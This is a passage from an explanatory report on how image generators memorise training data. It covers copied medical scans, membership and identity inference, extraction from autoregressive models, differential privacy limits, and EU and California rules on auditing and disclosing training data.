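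A hospital could copy this design for a small image generator, though 200 training runs is a lot. Nobody will do that many for a large text-to-image model, so the auditor can instead train one model, score thousands of varied canaries, and report the worst groups separately.

### Copies of medical scans

Copying is a particular concern for hospitals, some of which want to train a generator on private scans and share its synthetic scans in place of the real ones. This doesn't protect patients' privacy if the synthetic scans are copies.

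Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained latent diffusion models without captions on four medical datasets and generated as many images as each training set contained. On average, the models copied 37.2% of their training images, and 68.7% of the images they generated were copies. The table gives the results for the better of the two model designs. The last column is for models trained on randomly flipped and slightly rotated versions of the scans.

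| Scans | Training images | Training images copied | Outputs that were copies | Training images copied, with random flips and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-artery CT | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% | 36.0% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% | 27.1% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 6.3% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% | 5.6% |

To find copies, Dar and colleagues trained a network that gives similar vectors to altered versions of the same scan, then compared the vectors of training and generated scans. They set the threshold so that only 5% of training scans had an equally close match among real scans outside the training set, so some flags will be false. The same check flagged 5.9% of X-rays that the model had never seen. The 5.6% in the last row is therefore no higher than the false alarm rate, although they did find convincing near copies when they looked at flagged images. The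 32.6% without flips and rotations is far above that rate.

Two radiologists reviewed samples of the flagged images. Each judged 24 of 25 heart scans and 44 of 50 X-rays to be copies, but most of the copied X-rays had small differences from the originals, such as missing vessels. These differences may not protect the patient's privacy, because scans can identify people much as fingerprints do, as Aydin, Koch and colleagues (2025) point out in *RELICT-NI*.

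Over-training explains part of the copying. In their experiments on dataset size, Dar and colleagues made 2,000 passes over the brain scans and 3,000 over the X-rays. With 20,000 X-rays, the model copied 17.7% of the training images after 3,000 passes, compared with 5.7% when training was fixed at 100,000 steps. Image quality on the X-rays stopped improving after about 33,000 steps, but the number of copied images kept rising. Stopping there would have sacrificed little quality, but a developer who tracks only the quality score has no reason to stop.

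Aydin and colleagues found even more copying in a latent diffusion model of head CT scans showing brain bleeds. Raters judged 45 of 50 generated scans to be replicas of a training scan. The 774 training scans came from only 387 patients, each scanned twice within a day, so the training set effectively contained near-duplicates for every patient. A GAN trained on 1,782 images of brain arteries produced 5 replicas in 50 generated images. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not show that GANs are safer.

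Their procedure is a good template for an internal audit. For each generated scan, a program finds the nearest training scan and divides its distance by the average distance to the 50 nearest. The auditor looks at the scans with the lowest ratios and uses those judgments to set a threshold for the rest. For the CT scans, a simple image distance separated replicas from new scans perfectly. No measure separated them perfectly for the artery images, and the best method, which compared the shapes of the arteries, had a balanced accuracy of 0.79. Auditors should therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of scan.

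Discarding the copies and the unusual scans behind them also has a drawback. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?*, note that diffusion models already often learn rare diseases and uncommon devices badly, which makes diagnostic tools trained on synthetic scans less fair.

### Identifying a person from other photographs

Most people who worry that a face model was trained on their photographs don't know which ones the developer scraped, so they can only supply other photographs of themselves. In *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) tried to determine from such photographs whether a person was in the training data.

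Their test covers random parts of each photograph, adds noise and lets the model restore it. It records the reconstruction error at every timestep, then combines the average error μ and its variation σ over all the photographs:

score = exp(−(σ + μ))

The test classifies a person as being in the training data if the score is at least 0.5, which happens when σ + μ is below 0.69. With eight photographs per person, the test was right 92% of the time on a latent diffusion model trained on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of news photographs, and 78% of the time on one trained on CelebA. The AUCs were 0.90 and 0.74, respectively.

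There are good reasons to doubt the 92%. Vora and colleagues give two incompatible descriptions of their data split, one in which the same person can appear in both the training and held-out photographs and one in which no person does. If some of the eight photographs were in the training set, the test may have detected only those. Only 1,680 of the 5,749 people in LFW have more than one photograph, so people with eight are an unusual minority, probably celebrities and politicians. The fixed cut-off also does not account for how hard a photograph is to restore, which affects every test based on reconstruction error. The test also requires the model's weights.

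An inside auditor could settle whether a model has learned something about individuals that carries over to new pictures. The developer would exclude a random sample of people from training and withhold a few photographs of everyone else. If the withheld photographs of included people scored better than photographs of excluded people, that would show it has.

Such carry-over happens in diagnostic classifiers. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's old records shifted the model's predictions on that patient's later records, even when the patient's health had changed. This could lead to a wrong diagnosis even without an attacker.

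### Image models that predict tokens

Developers can also choose an autoregressive image model instead of a diffusion model. It turns a picture into a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text, and predicts them in order. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* compared the two kinds of model, all trained on ImageNet, using the ImageNet validation set as non-members.

Autoregressive image models assign a probability to every token in a picture, and each probability gives some evidence about whether the picture was in the training data. A membership test compares these probabilities with and without the picture's class label. On VAR-d30, which has 2.1 billion parameters, the test identified 94.57% of training pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. The best available test identified 6.38% on the most exposed diffusion model. A test for whether a whole dataset was used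 in training needed 4 pictures for VAR-d30 and at least 200 for the diffusion models.

Model size explains much of this. The tests identified only 3.05% of the members for the smallest VAR model, which has 310 million parameters. That is less than for the most vulnerable diffusion model. The rate also stayed below 4% for the MAR models, which generate each token with a small diffusion network. But the largest difference is still between big autoregressive models and diffusion models of similar image quality. The same plain loss test beat guessing on the autoregressive models and found nothing on the diffusion models. Better tests for diffusion models could narrow the gap.

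The team also recovered 698 training images from VAR-d30 with only 5,000 generations, whereas *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* used 175 million for Stable Diffusion. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the VAR attack first ran the training images through the model to find the 5,000 most promising, then supplied the opening tokens of each. VAR predicts an image from coarse to fine, so those tokens amount to a tiny thumbnail. This is not extraction in the strict sense, because an outsider would need part of the picture, but it is an easy check for an inside auditor. The attack reproduced no validation images, so the model was not simply good at guessing the rest of a picture.

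### What differential privacy guarantees

All the measurements so far describe what particular tests can find. Differential privacy limits what any test can find, including ones that nobody has invented. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one image. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

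The smaller ε is, the less the image can influence the model. δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Any membership test on that image must then satisfy

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With ε at 1, a test with an FPR of 1% can find at most about 2.7% of members. With ε at 8, the formula sets no useful limit at that FPR, because e^8 is nearly 3,000. At an FPR of 0.01%, it still limits the test to finding about 30% of members.

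An auditor can use the same formula to check a developer's claimed ε. The canary test above found 20% of the planted pictures at an FPR of 1%. The ratio of these rates is 20, which implies an ε of about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). Even allowing for the small counts, this would contradict a claimed ε of 1, probably because the developer made a mistake in the code or the accounting.

The usual method, DP-SGD, computes a gradient for each image during training, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds the gradients up and then adds random noise. The length limit keeps any single image from changing the weights much, and the noise hides the small change it does make.

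DP-SGD reduces image quality most when the dataset is small. The noise needed to hide one image is the same size whether a batch has 100 images or 10,000, so it disturbs the average gradient 100 times less in the larger batch. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* applied DP-SGD to models trained on about 1,000 images. This weakened the attacks, but image quality fell too far for the models to be useful. A hospital with 1,000 scans faces much the same problem. Knolle says that differential privacy can protect diagnostic classifiers while keeping their accuracy, but that result may not apply to generators, which have to learn fine detail rather than output a few numbers. A developer can reduce the loss of quality by training first on public images and using DP-SGD only for the private ones, though the privacy guarantee then covers only the private images.

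The differential privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Knolle and colleagues protected each record with an ε of 1 and found that some patients' privacy loss exceeded this limit because they had contributed several records. For a patient with five scans, ε can be as high as 5, which raises the maximum true positive rate of a membership test at an FPR of 1% from 2.7% to 99%. Near-duplicates of a web photograph weaken the guarantee in the same way. To protect people, a developer has to group each person's images before training and limit the influence of each group.

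### When a model counts as anonymous

In the EU, the results of such audits can decide whether privacy law applies to a model at all. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data and leaves anonymous information alone. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, considered in Opinion 28/2024 whether a model trained on personal data can be anonymous. EDPB (2024) answered that regulators must decide case by case. For a model to qualify, two things must be very unlikely for every person in the data:

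- that someone could extract their personal data from the model directly
- that queries to the model would return their personal data, deliberately or by accident

Regulators have to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. They can expect more testing of a public model than of one only employees can reach, but they should also consider that an internal model could leak.

Some models immediately fail the test for anonymity, such as the EDPB's example of a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate that voice. An image model fine-tuned on photographs of one person to make new pictures of them would seem to fail for the same reason.

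For other models, the phrase "for any data subject" sets a very high standard. Suppose an auditor tries to extract 3,000 randomly chosen training images and recovers none. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the method could extract fewer than about one training image in 1,000. In a training set of 160 million, that could still be up to 160,000 images. Generating a million pictures without finding a copy has a similar limitation, since up to three outputs per million could still be copies, and a popular service may produce millions a day. Auditors therefore have to replace random checks with searches aimed at the images most at risk, such as duplicates, isolated pictures and images with unusual captions.

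The choice of attack depends on how people can access the model. For a hosted service, the auditor would try likely captions and prompt searches. For a model with public weights, the auditor should also search for a trigger embedding, using comparable images from outside the training set to decide how many search steps to allow, and should switch off any defence that a user could remove. The EDPB warns that passing such tests is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. A differential privacy guarantee with a small ε for each person would support a broader claim, provided that tests with canaries did not contradict it.

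An AUC near 0.5 would support the claim only weakly, because it is an average, and an attacker could still identify a few people almost perfectly. It is less clear whether successful membership inference is enough to disprove the claim. The 2024 opinion lists it among the attacks that a developer should test. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data*, the draft treats finding out that someone's data was in a training set as a possible breach of anonymity in itself, even if the attacker learns nothing else.

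Under the draft, anonymity also depends on who holds the data, so the same dataset can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). If the same reasoning applies to models, a scan generator could be anonymous for a company with no patient records but not for a hospital that could match its outputs to patients. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026. The EU is separately considering changes to the GDPR itself in its Digital Omnibus proposal.

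### What developers must disclose

Disclosure rules require developers to describe their training data, but not to examine the model. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. This applies to open models too. Under the template the European Commission published in July 2025, developers name the large public datasets they used and describe their licensed, scraped, user-supplied and synthetic data. For scraped data, they list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer.

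Under the Act as adopted, the duty began on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026.

The Act also requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, has a copyright chapter that gives more detail. Companies that sign it commit to respecting machine-readable opt-outs when they crawl the web, taking steps to keep their models from producing infringing copies, and naming a contact for complaints. Extraction tests are most relevant to the commitment about copies, because a developer can run them before and after adding a safeguard.

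Starting 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, roughly how many data points there are, and whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information.

None of these summaries lists individual images. The AI Act also does not explicitly address membership inference, according to *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026).

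### What a test can tell a regulator

A regulator may suspect that a developer left a collection out of its training data summary. If the collection is a photographer's website, it may fall outside the top 10% of domains, so proof that the model trained on its pictures would not show that the summary is false. The pictures could also have come from a listed source that had reposted them. A dataset-level test is more likely to work for a large named collection, but only if the regulator has comparable pictures that the developer could not have used. Distinctive marks in a model's output, like the distorted Getty watermarks from Stable Diffusion, are easier to interpret, and a regulator could reasonably cite them when demanding records.

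Confirming that images were excluded from training is harder than confirming that they were included. A developer might say that it removed every picture from artists who opted out. If a regulator then extracts one of those pictures from the model, the claim is probably false. Finding nothing makes the claim hardly any more likely to be true, because large models reproduce very few of their training images and older membership tests barely beat guessing on these models.

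An inspector with inside access can do somewhat better by scoring three groups of comparable pictures: the supposedly removed ones, known members, and pictures that the developer withheld from training at random. If the members score clearly better than the withheld pictures, and the removed pictures score like the withheld ones, the result supports the developer's claim of removal. If members and withheld pictures score the same, the test cannot detect training on this kind of picture, so the inspector learns nothing about the removal. With a weak per-image test, each group may need well over a thousand pictures to reliably show a difference between members and withheld pictures.

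Even that comparison could miss the most likely mistake, which is leaving in copies of the artist's pictures from other sites. An opt-out usually covers only the artist's own website, and a few remaining copies among thousands of pictures would hardly change the group's average.

### Records and inspections

Searching the training data finds those copies directly. For this a developer needs a manifest that records every file in the training set, with its source address, caption, download date, file hash and the filters it passed. An ordinary file hash changes when someone resizes a picture, so the manifest also needs a fingerprint that stays similar after small edits, such as an SSCD vector. A list of web addresses alone is not enough, because links stop working and the list doesn't show which pictures the developer managed to download.

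The EDPB's 2024 opinion already asks for something similar when a developer claims that its model is anonymous. Ideally, the documentation should give regulators the source addresses for each training dataset and the measures taken for each source, along with reports of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. These records go to the regulator and are far more detailed than the public summaries.

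A developer can leave files out of a manifest, so inspectors need ways to check it. They can compare its size with the training logs. If the logs show 500,000 steps with 2,048 images each, the model processed about 1.02 billion images, counting repeats. A manifest of 170 million images would imply about six passes, so if the training code made only four, some 86 million images are missing from the manifest. Inspectors can also post randomly marked pictures on a site that has opted out, then look for them in the manifest and the crawler's logs. If the pictures appear in neither but the model ranks the real markers unusually high, the records are probably incomplete. The rank bound for random markers gives this test a known error rate.

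The AI Act follows a similar order. The Commission can request documents from a developer and, if they are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model itself through an interface or its source code.

Developers may object that a full manifest is a trade secret. An inspector can address this objection by running the search on the developer's own computers. For a complaint about 2,000 photographs, the inspector would compute their fingerprints, compare them with the stored ones and take away only the list of matches.
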